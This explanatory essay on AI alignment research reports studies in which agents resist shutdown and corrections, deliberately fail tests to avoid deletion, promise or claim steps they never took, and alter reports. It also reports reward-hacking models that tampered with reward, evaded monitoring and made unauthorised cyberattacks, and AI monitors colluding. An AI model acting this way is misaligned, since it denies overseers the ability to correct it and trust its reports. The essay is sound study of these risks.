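| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

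Without a signature check on requests, the models that obeyed the operator most reliably were often the easiest for an impostor to stop. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the false requests but also 23% of the genuine ones. With the check, it obeyed every genuine request on these tasks. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be reasonable doubt about who is asking.

In tests based on real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures to stop came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the request doesn't explain every failure. Kimi K3 confirmed one request and then put off stopping because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". Biyani and colleagues also point out that they tested only what happens once a request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score.

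*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more room to resist. In each of its 142 scenarios, a simulated person gives the agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, give up access to a system or report its own fault, and then says nothing more. Across 15 models and 6,944 runs, agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome their principal needed in 26.4% of cases. In 70% of those cases, that outcome never happened.

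The rate of self-preservation ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though both are Google language models. This is evidence against any version of Omohundro's claim that implies capable systems resist to a similar degree whatever their design. Results for a single model also depend on the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped when an operator ordered it to in Biyani and colleagues' test, but it had the highest rate of self-preservation in Zhang and colleagues' test, where the decision was its own. Some of the behaviour that Zhang and colleagues counted as self-preservation may be desirable. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person, as an uncertain robot should in the off-switch game.

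The agents also gave mixed reasons, citing their own fate in 37% of the cases and their task in 30%. Because stated reasons can be misleading, Zhang and colleagues also compared scenarios that differed in a single respect. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when it would not. But a coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs, and in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a clinic's notes. Threatening the agent with restriction instead of deletion halved the runs in which it blocked the outcome, from 24% to 12%, but did not change resistance for the sake of the task, so a remedy for one motive may not affect the other.

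Agents that resisted seldom refused outright. In 35% of self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the step its principal needed but never took it, and in another 9% it claimed to have taken a step it had not taken. A principal who read only the conversation would have thought her correction had worked. She could find these failures by checking logs of the agent's actions, but in a further 13% of cases the agent used the right tool and altered what it submitted, for example by leaving important facts out of a report.

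## Coordination: when agents that each do as asked produce a bad result together

Even if an agent knows exactly what its principal wants, pursues nothing else and stops when told, the principal can still lose because of what other agents do. Suppose two bottle factories with different owners draw water from the same lake and discharge their waste into it. Each has an AI agent that must decide whether to filter its factory's waste for the coming month, without knowing what the other will do. Filtering costs a factory $1,000 and prevents $2,000 in damage to the other factory's machinery. If neither filters, each earns $1,000. The table shows monthly profits in thousands of dollars, with factory A's first.

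| | B filters | B dumps |
|---|---|---|
| **A filters** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A dumps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B filters, A earns $3,000 by dumping and $2,000 by filtering. If B dumps, A earns $1,000 by dumping and nothing by filtering. A's agent therefore serves its owner best by dumping, whatever B does, and the same is true of B's agent. Both dump, and each owner earns $1,000, when each would have earned $2,000 if both had filtered.

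Game theorists call this the *prisoner's dilemma*. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for dumping while the other filters, R is the payoff when both filter, P is the payoff when both dump, and S is the payoff for filtering alone. The condition depends only on the payoffs, so two foremen or two governments with these payoffs have the same problem. It wouldn't hold if one person owned both factories, because agents that served her would compare total profits of 4, 3 and 2, and both would filter.

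Making agents more generous doesn't easily solve the problem. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, point out that an agent with access to someone's bank account shouldn't give money away without permission, and that one negotiating a contract shouldn't split the difference if it can get a better deal. As long as B's agent dumps, a generous agent costs A's owner $1,000 a month.

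Current language models mostly behave as the theory predicts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games of this kind, including one with the payoffs above, and told each model to maximise its own points. The newer models nearly always chose the selfish action, while GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games. When the experimenters simulated users switching to whichever models scored best, the more cooperative models lost their users and everyone's payoff fell.

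### Conflict, miscoordination and harm to outsiders

The agents at the lake fail because their principals' interests conflict, but agents can also fail when they have the same goal. Suppose one owner has a bottle plant and a cap plant, each with its own agent, and is considering a new bottle size. She earns $4,000 if both plants switch, $2,000 if neither does, and nothing if only one does, because the caps won't fit. An agent that puts the chance of the other switching at *p* expects to earn her $4,000 × *p* by switching and $2,000 × (1 − *p*) by staying, so it switches only if *p* is above one third. If two loyal agents each put *p* below one third, both will stay, and their owner will earn $2,000 less than if both had switched.

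A phone call between the plants would solve this problem, but it wouldn't help at the lake, where each agent could promise to filter and then dump. Agents can also miss a good joint outcome even when neither has a reason to cheat. Tewolde and colleagues also used the *stag hunt*, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but each can catch a hare alone. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the stag.

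Agents may also cooperate successfully at someone else's expense. Suppose the two factories are choosing prices, with "keep the price high" in place of "filter" and "undercut" in place of "dump". The payoffs could be the same, and the owners would again gain if both agents cooperated, but their customers, whom neither agent works for, would pay more. Here the dilemma protects the customers because each agent has a reason to undercut the other. The same market competition can check a single badly aligned agent.

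### Whether alignment carries over to groups

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment "does not compose". Individually aligned systems can form a harmful group, and an aligned group can do harm once it deals with other people and institutions. For example, many public offices have relied on it taking time and money to submit hundreds of comments or applications. If AI agents make this quick and cheap, an office can be overwhelmed even though each agent has filed only what its client properly asked for.

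Großmann also cites experiments. Giordano De Marzo and colleagues found that pressure to conform can push a population of agents towards the opposite of the opinion each holds by default. Mason Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared objective and a private channel. Some used the channel to pursue conflicting goals, although agents that discussed colluding did not always do it. Tanav Singh Bajaj and colleagues changed a group's decisions by changing the order in which the agents interacted, while keeping the models and prompts the same.

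As Großmann concedes, none of these studies shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they met, so flaws in individual agents could explain the bad group results. The lake example avoids this problem because its agents serve their owners perfectly by assumption. It proves that agents can produce a bad result as a group even when each is aligned with its own principal.

Alignment would carry over from individual agents to the group much better if the agents shared a goal. If every agent pursued the total welfare of everyone affected, none could gain by departing from the best joint plan, so the group would fail only through ignorance or mutual doubt, as the bottle and cap plants did. Großmann argues that human values don't supply such a goal, because they differ between people and change over time, partly under the influence of AI. The claim that alignment doesn't compose therefore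 depends heavily on people wanting different things, which was a problem for collective decisions long before AI.

Even if nobody can guarantee that a group of aligned agents will be aligned, most such groups might still behave well. Finding out how often they fail requires experiments.

### Teams built from one model

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams built from the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main tests used its model Claude Opus 4.1. In ten tasks, an AI consultancy wrote a business plan for a client. The researchers based each task on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. One client is a regional bank that wants to grow and raise its profits, as Countrywide Financial did before it paid $335 million to settle allegations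 of discriminatory lending.

In two other tasks, a software team built a program to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Either program could score better on its business goal by harming outsiders, because false articles attracted more views and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

The consultancy's agents had roles such as research director or web-search intern, and emailed one another. The single agent received the list of roles and an instruction to simulate a discussion among them. A language model graded each plan for business value and for "ethics", which meant adherence to the principles that Anthropic trains its models to follow. The software scores came from running the programs. All scores range from 0 to 1, and the next table shows the team's average minus the single agent's for Opus 4.1 and its successor,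 Opus 4.5.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, teams did better for the client than single agents but worse on ethics in all three settings. Single agents sometimes refused a consultancy task, and each refusal received a perfect ethics score, but refusals explain only about 22% of the ethics gap. Human raters who judged 74 of the plans gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38.

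The transcripts suggest two causes. The first is that managers divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections didn't consider who might get hurt. The second is that agents that did raise concerns had little effect. In the consultancy, other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent did so, despite having built a more balanced method itself. Adding more review did not close the gap.

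The borrowers, patients and readers in these tasks were nobody's principal, although the developer wanted its models to protect them. So the teams served their clients better than single agents did, and the developer and outsiders worse. This supports Großmann's warning, but a gap is not inevitable, since it nearly vanished with Opus 4.5 in two of the three settings. In the news task, Opus 4.5 improved single agents and teams by the same amount, so the gap didn't change. Shen and colleagues also found no consistent gap in OpenAI's GPT models, partly because single agents using GPT-4.1 scored badly on ethics too. A developer who has tested only single agents therefore can't tell how a team will behave. The study didn't include human consultancies, so it can't show whether people under the same instructions would have done better.

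### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that states and markets serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. People who are needed can bargain, strike or leave. Suppose a government raises $80 of every $100 from taxes on wages. If a tenth of its workers strike, it loses $8 of every $100. If it raises only $5 from wages and the rest from AI companies, the same strike costs it 50 cents.

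*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the conference version of the paper, adds that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. AI could also give that state more influence over culture and behaviour, making it harder for citizens to organise. This could happen without any AI system seeking power. Each company would replace workers because its rivals did, and each ministry would rely on AI advice because it was better. The paper concludes that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

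The mechanism does not require AI. Some governments that depend on oil revenue give their citizens little say. Norway, however, remained a democracy after it found oil in 1969, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of income. But Norway still needed its citizens' work.

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that people would still own capital even if they earned no wages, and could have AI invest it for them. Davidson also argues that only a few countries and companies would lead in AI, so their leaders could coordinate, and truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose control. Davidson thinks it is much more likely that a small group ends up with power than that everyone loses it. Davidson guesses that if developers solve alignment, universal disempowerment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power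 or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argued that shareholders often have little idea what their companies are doing, yet the companies largely serve their interests. But shareholders rely on the state to enforce their property rights. Someone who loses her savings today can still earn a wage, which she couldn't do if nobody needed her work. People who own no capital would also find little comfort in Davidson's account, because they lose their influence whether it passes to a few other people or to nobody.

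Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such scenarios for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops in these scenarios only make matters worse, whereas real societies also produce protest and political conflict that can reverse a trend. This is a good reason to doubt that the slide would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect resistance to succeed, because strikes lose their force when employers don't need workers. Votes and protests could still work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that disempowerment is permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining influence, and that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the arrangement.

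### Remedies that AI agents could use

People often escape situations like the one at the lake by changing the payoffs. Suppose the owners sign an enforceable contract under which a factory that dumps pays the other $2,000. Once these payments are counted, A earns 2 by filtering and 1 by dumping, whether B filters or dumps. The same is true for B, so both filter. Any payment above $1,000 would have the same effect, as would a legal fine above $1,000 if inspectors could tell who had dumped.

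Repeated dealings can keep agents cooperating without a court. Suppose that after each month there is an 80% chance of another, and that each agent filters until the other dumps, then dumps for ever. The game lasts five months on average, so filtering throughout earns 2 × 5 = 10. An agent that dumps from the start earns 3 in the first month and 1 in each of the other four, or 7 in all. If the chance of another month is below 50%, dumping earns more.

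Tewolde and colleagues tested several such mechanisms on language models. Without any mechanism, the models achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. They achieved 59% when they played repeatedly with the same partner, 70% with a mediator that acts for the players who delegate their choice to it, and 80% with contracts. When the experimenters again simulated users switching to the best-scoring models, all three mechanisms reached at least 99%. Reputation, where agents met a new partner each round and could see that partner's record, worked much less well, at 23% to 32%.

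AI agents can probably use contracts about as well as people do, provided somebody enforces them. The experiment enforced its contracts automatically, but a court can't usefully fine an agent that owns nothing, so it has to find the principal. For this kind of reason, Großmann wants those who deploy agents to remain identifiable and accountable. Reputation seems harder to use, since the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record. A bad reputation also has little effect if an owner can escape it by renaming the agent.

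Agents made of code have the advantage that they can show each other the rules they will follow. Suppose each factory owner submits a short program that will choose for her after reading the other owner's program. A program could filter if the other's code is identical to its own, and otherwise dump. If both owners submit this program, both factories filter. An owner who submits anything else makes the other factory dump, so she earns at most $1,000 instead of $2,000. Duclaux and colleagues note that company bylaws and constitutions can serve as commitments of this kind, but an individual can't show a stranger the rule that will govern her choice.

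Language models can already read simple programs of this sort. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner showed them the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right up to 88% of the time. But nobody can read a language model's weights this way, so a model would have to hand the decision to a program to make such a commitment.

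Verification also helps agents keep bargains that harm outsiders. Duclaux and colleagues found that programs in simulated prisoner's dilemmas cooperated more when they could learn more about each other. Developers often use one AI system to check another. If each system gains by reporting the other, but both do better when neither reports, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if they cooperate, the developer never hears of any misconduct. In the story that gave the dilemma its name, the police, like the developer, wanted each prisoner to inform on the other.

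## From the general claim to a particular AI system: the argument premise by premise

Someone can accept everything Wiener wrote about the bottle factory and still doubt that a particular AI system is dangerous. To persuade him, we would need an argument with at least five premises:

1. Any powerful optimiser with a flawed objective tends to produce bad results unless somebody corrects it.
2. This system is a powerful optimiser.
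3. Its objective is flawed.
4. Nobody will correct it in time.
5. The uncorrected result would be grave.

The bottle factory meets the first four, and its owner goes bankrupt. That is bad for him, his workers and his creditors, but everyone else can buy bottles from another firm.

General theory supplies the first premise, subject to the conditions about scarcity and omitted goods that Zhuang, Hadfield-Menell and Neth worked out. It also implies that a flawed objective is likely, since nobody has ever written down everything they want. We know from theory that correction requires, among other things, timely information and an agent with no reason to resist, but we have to examine the system and its operators to find out whether they meet these requirements. The harm also depends on what the system can affect, so the same flaw could do more damage in an agent that runs a power grid than in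 a chatbot that sends text to one user. General theory cannot establish whether the system is a powerful optimiser, so we have to examine the system itself.

Flaws also vary in size. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that people's values differ, so an AI whose values fell within the human range might be no worse to have in charge than a stranger. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile, because leaving out a single component such as boredom could lead to a future in which people repeat the same perfect moment for ever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like one, yet networks trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. This is a good answer to the worry that training will drop whole components of what people want. It doesn't help when a component is missing from the training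 itself, because a network trained on pictures of noseless faces would draw noseless faces.

Grace also warns that the meanings of "goal-directed" and "powerful optimiser" can change partway through such an argument. An agent that always takes whichever action scores best on one fixed ranking of outcomes has a reason to control anything that might be useful. But no physical system can do all the calculation this takes. Real systems are what Grace calls "pseudo-agents", which push towards a goal in many circumstances without seizing every opportunity to reach it. They range from a thermostat to a system that upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A robot could keep a house tidy using only a vast list of reflexes, and it would never look for strange new ways to do it. Buyers might prefer that robot, just as employers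 often prefer staff who follow rules predictably. The argument works only if the first premise is true of systems that optimise in the same way, and to the same degree, as the system in question.

### What counts as an optimiser

Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization* (2020), defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, called the *basin of attraction*, even when something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley is an optimising system because it rolls back down after a push, but a satellite is not, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it stays there.

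Flint's example from computing is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess *x* and repeatedly moves the guess a little in whichever direction reduces (*x*² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, it still ends at 1.414, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong answer. The basin of starting guesses that lead to 1.414 doesn't include every number, though Flint writes as if it does. A guess of −1 leads to −1.414, and with Flint's step size, a guess of 100 makes each later guess land further from the answer than the last.

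The definition excludes a bottle cap. The researcher Daniel Filan had used the cap as a counterexample to other definitions because it keeps water in a small space. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and a drop that did get out wouldn't return.

Flint compares optimising systems by their *robustness*, the range of disturbances they can absorb, and their *retargetability*, whether a tiny change can give them a new target without making them less robust. They also differ in whether they can be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. A robot that moves a vase can be divided this way, but a tree cannot, even though it can grow a new trunk after being felled. The table below applies the definition to five systems.

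| System | A disturbance it recovers from | A disturbance that defeats it | How to change its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, furnace and house | An open window | A candle under the sensor | Turn the dial |
| Chess program and board | An opponent's good move | Someone closing the program | Reverse the sign of its scores for positions |
| Bacteria under natural selection | A drug that kills most of them | A drug that kills all of them | Change their surroundings |
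| Firm | The loss of a supplier | The loss of its whole market | Change the managers' bonuses |
| Language model working as an agent | Messages urging it to drop its task | For some models, a record of earlier mistakes | Rewrite a sentence of its instructions |

All five fit the definition to some extent, so fitting it can't be enough to make a system dangerous. The thermostat holds one number steady against a few kinds of disturbance. A good chess program is far more powerful, since it steers towards the tiny fraction of games that end in checkmate, against an opponent trying to stop it. But it has this power only on the board, and it does nothing to stop someone closing the program. Since a system can be a powerful optimiser in one domain and not optimise at all in another, the argument depends on its power in the domain where the result would be grave.

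A firm can absorb many more kinds of disturbance than a chess program can, because it can replace staff, borrow money and enter new markets. But its departments may work against each other, which makes its target harder to identify. Firms are a common counterexample to the whole argument, because people have lived with them for centuries. Natural selection is even harder to fit to the definition, because its target changes with the environment, and biologists and their readers disagree about what that target is.

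In Flint's view, a network that only labels faces is not an optimising system. The same seems true of a language model that answers one question and stops, since it has no chance to recover from a disturbance. A model that works as an agent over many steps does have that chance, and Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested how well such agents recover in *Inherited Goal Drift*. They told agents to maximise the profits of a simulated fund, then sent them news and messages urging them to invest in companies with low emissions instead. An agent's *drift* was 0 if it put the whole budget into the stocks its instructions favoured and 1 if it put everything into the others.

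Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at or very near zero. Menon and colleagues then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had it continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally went on drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. So although persuasion did not push these models out of their basin of attraction, another agent's mistakes did push several of them out. In a further test, the goal was replaced with its opposite after 15 steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal. All these models have stronger successors, so the test will stay relevant longer than the ranking.

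A single sentence can usually redirect a language model to a new task, so it is unclear what "its objective" means in the argument. The phrase could mean the task in the current instructions or the tendencies left by training. A user can rewrite a careless instruction, but a flaw from training is present in every copy of the model.

There is no accepted way to measure how strongly a model pursues a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one attempt, which involves measuring a model's abilities on small subtasks and then estimating how fully it uses them on a larger task. The results differed from ordinary task-performance scores, and motivational prompts changed them only moderately. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that researchers must look inside the model as well as at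 its behaviour. It reports that an agent finding its way across a grid had a rough internal map of its own position and the goal's. As *Defining optimization* notes, even a perfect formal definition might not let anyone determine in practice whether a given system meets it.

### Whether language models fail systematically

A powerful optimiser with the wrong objective should fail in much the same way every time, because it steers around obstacles to the same bad outcome. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether language models do this. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and divided its errors into two parts:

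error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake and close to 1 for a model whose answers scatter around the right answer.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, 500 software repairs, and questions such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. Variance made up a larger share of the error on tasks that took more reasoning or more actions. Because harder questions take longer, they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although the two halves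 were about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their error-incoherence stayed level or rose slightly. The researchers also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they improved faster at aiming for the lowest point than at reaching it reliably.

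The paper also includes a survey of 15 people. Four listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions. Of the other 11, some ranked the list by intelligence and the rest by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent goal would explain each entity's behaviour. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. This is weak evidence, since it records the impressions of a few people.

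Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. They imagined an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The first premise wouldn't apply to that AI, because it isn't optimising for anything in particular. The AI would still be dangerous to people living nearby, but showing this would take a different, fairly simple argument.

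Error-incoherence can be misleading when failures are rare. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 99% of runs and the same wrong answer in the other 1%. With squared error, which one version of the method uses, 99% of this model's error is variance. A model that sabotaged a task in the same way in 1% of runs would therefore score as highly incoherent. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a related objection, that a system with tiny errors could have very high error-incoherence and still work effectively against people's interests. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the Hot Mess paper, replied that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, because it consistently achieves an outcome that nobody wanted. That is true only if the schemer acts on its scheme in most runs of the same task.

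The critique also objected that the paper's abstract stressed the few settings in which larger models did worse. In reply, the research team conceded that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein still considers the link with task length extremely robust. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the link but questions whether it reveals anything about the models. A long chain of plausible reasoning may justify more of the available answers than a short one, whoever does the reasoning.

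Other research has found errors that are far from random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas random guessing would produce 33%. More accurate models agreed with each other more, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. On the exam questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the errors had been independent noise, the vote would have removed most of them.

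These findings can all be true, because Hägele and colleagues compared repeated runs of one model and Kim and colleagues compared different models. Models can also share a mistake that serves no goal, as when fifteen of them had the same misconception about Colombian law.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) bears more directly on goals. It tested models for cyclic preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. These cycles became rarer as models grew, and in the largest models their probability was below 1%. A single scale of value also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. An optimiser needs consistent preferences of this kind, but a model can state them when questioned without acting on them.

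Reward hacking is the clearest case of models acting systematically on the wrong objective. According to *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers at Anthropic trained a large model on 80 sets of tasks in which they knew it could cheat. In simulated tests, the model then carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. The researchers found no evidence that it sought to preserve itself or cared about reward beyond the current task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), after researchers trained models to reward hack, the models' behaviour shifted towards whatever they believed the grader would favour more than it had before this training.

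Training that rewards cheating doesn't always have such broad effects. The model in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* learned some tricks and could find new ones, but rarely did more than look for easy ways to succeed. Cheating can also be rare in ordinary use. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, 14 models tried to score without doing the work in 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%), and tampering with the grader never raised a score.

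Hägele and colleagues allowed for failures of this kind. They thought their own tasks had no serious flaws in what they rewarded, and they expected that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve. Their results therefore suggest that a model is less likely to develop a stable goal of its own by accident, and that it is more important to check what its training rewarded. They don't show that language models are too disorganised to be dangerous optimisers.

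### Whether natural selection got what it selected for

People who expect trained systems to end up with the wrong goals often cite human evolution. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes, but it gave them hunger and a liking for sex. He wrote that when their descendants became able to reason about genes, they invented condoms instead of starting to eat and have sex in order to pass their genes on.

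*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* quotes this passage and replies that only the score matters, meaning the number of gene copies. By that measure humans are an enormous success, with about eight billion people compared with a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. The post adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations, built by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants that died out.

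Commenters objected that selection favours genes that become more common *relative to their rivals*, whether or not the population grows. Suppose the carriers of a gene always leave 5% more offspring than their neighbours without it, but the gene also harms the whole population, cutting everyone's offspring by 20% once everybody has it. The gene will spread to everybody because its carriers do better at every stage. Each individual will then leave 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 times as many offspring as before the gene appeared. By the relative measure, selection has succeeded completely, even though the population is shrinking. The post's author replied that a gene that took over a species while reducing it from a million members to ten would get a perfect score on that measure. A critic accepted this, because avoiding extinction is not a goal of evolution.

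Much of this dispute is therefore about what the target was. People who choose to have fewer children than they could are failing if the target was relative frequency, but they belong to a very successful species if it was total numbers. The two sides are also looking at different moments. Births per woman have fallen from about five in the early 1960s to about 2.3, not far above the 2.1 or so that keeps a population steady, yet the population is still growing. The desire for sex served reproduction well until reliable contraception separated the two, much as the proxy in the square-root example at first rose together with the true value.

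One commenter pointed out that if we assume the extreme result of any search was its goal, we will never find a misaligned system. AI developers can avoid this mistake because they write down what earns a high score before training begins. They still have to find out what the trained model pursues, which is the harder question, as it is with people.

Either reading gives us only a single case as evidence about trained networks. Condom use shows that a process can select for one result and produce agents that knowingly pursue another, but not how often this happens. The population figures show that badly matched motives can produce a high score for a very long time. But those figures are a total over billions of individuals, many of whom left no descendants, and a developer whose one powerful system fails badly can't count on billions of others to make up for it.

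Training also differs from selection because it adjusts the network itself, while selection changes genes, and each brain then develops its own motives from those genes and a lifetime of experience. When users put a model in a new situation, developers can add examples of it to the next round of training, whereas selection has had only two or three generations to respond to the contraceptive pill, which went on sale in 1960. This helps developers only in situations they have thought of and can score correctly. Experiments on trained models, such as those on reward hacking, are much better evidence of how training goes wrong than the evolution of apes is.

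### Putting numbers on the premises

We assume here that powerful optimisers with flawed objectives tend to produce bad results. The table gives probabilities for the other premises for two imaginary systems. Each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| It is a powerful optimiser | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Its objective is flawed | 0.95 | 0.95 |
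| Nobody corrects it in time | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The result is grave | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **All four** | **0.5%** | **21%** |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the general claim is not enough to estimate the risk from a particular system. The claim is equally true of A and B, and both are almost certain to have a flawed objective, yet B is 45 times as likely as A to cause a grave result.

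A calculation like this is easy to misuse. Suppose there are equal numbers of powerful and weak optimisers, and operators fail to correct half of the powerful ones and a tenth of the weak ones. The overall failure rate is then 30%, but the table should use 0.5 because by that row we have already assumed that the system is powerful. Using 0.3 would underestimate the risk. A small risk for one system may also mean a large risk for an industry. If 200 systems like A failed independently of one another, the chance of at least one grave result would be about 61%. If they were copies that always failed together, the chance would stay near 0.5%, but any failure would involve all 200.

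One of three conclusions people draw from the generality of Wiener's problem is that concern about AI is robust to changes of technique. The general claim isn't specific to neural networks, so a new way of training them can't refute it. Suppose someone thought that one system in 20 had a flawed objective, and the general theory persuades him that 19 in 20 do. His estimate for A rises from 0.025% to 0.5%, and his estimate for B from 1.1% to 21%. A new technique wouldn't undo that argument, but it could lower his estimates in other ways, for example by producing capable systems that work by reflex, like the robot that tidies the house.

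Others object that a claim which is true of everything can't single out a dangerous system. The same arithmetic supports this objection, because the general theory multiplied both estimates by 19, so B remained exactly 45 times as risky as A. The theory wouldn't help an inspector who had time to examine only one of the two decide which to examine. But the objection applies to using the general claim to rank systems, and someone can accept it and still be worried about both.

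The remaining view is that the generality of these problems supplies one premise of the argument but does not settle its conclusion. Grace comes close to this in observing that the forces that make systems goal-directed have finite strength, that disaster requires a particular degree of goal-directedness, and that nobody knows either quantity without investigating. This view is the best supported of the three, provided we add that general theory also supplies much of the support for the premise that objectives are flawed. The view also affects where to look for safety. If the developers of B improved its objective and lowered the chance of a flaw from 0.95 to 0.85, the risk would fall from 21% to 19%. If they kept the flawed objective but lowered the chance of failing to correct it from 0.5 to 0.1, the risk would fall to about 4%.

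## Corporations and hired agents: whether the argument proves too much

None of the five premises is about computers. A company can also be a powerful optimiser with a flawed objective that nobody corrects in time, so if the premises justify worry about AI, they should justify worry about companies too. We know much more about how companies fail than about how AI fails, and the American bank Wells Fargo is a well-documented case.

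### The accounts at Wells Fargo

In 1998 Wells Fargo began to concentrate on selling more products to its existing customers, and its best-known target was eight products per household. The bank later admitted, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Criminal and Civil Investigations* (2020), that between 2002 and 2016 employees under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts and cards in customers' names without asking. They also forged signatures and moved customers' money into the new accounts, which people in the bank called "simulated funding". An outside review of accounts opened since 2009 found about 3.5 million that customers might not have authorised.

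The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the pressure in the branches in December 2013, and the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank in 2015. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to the city and two federal regulators. It also fired thousands of employees, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Wells Fargo settles fake account scandal for $3 billion*. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing, and it lifted that restriction only in 2025. The $3 billion settlement of 2020 equaled about eight weeks of the bank's 2019 profit.

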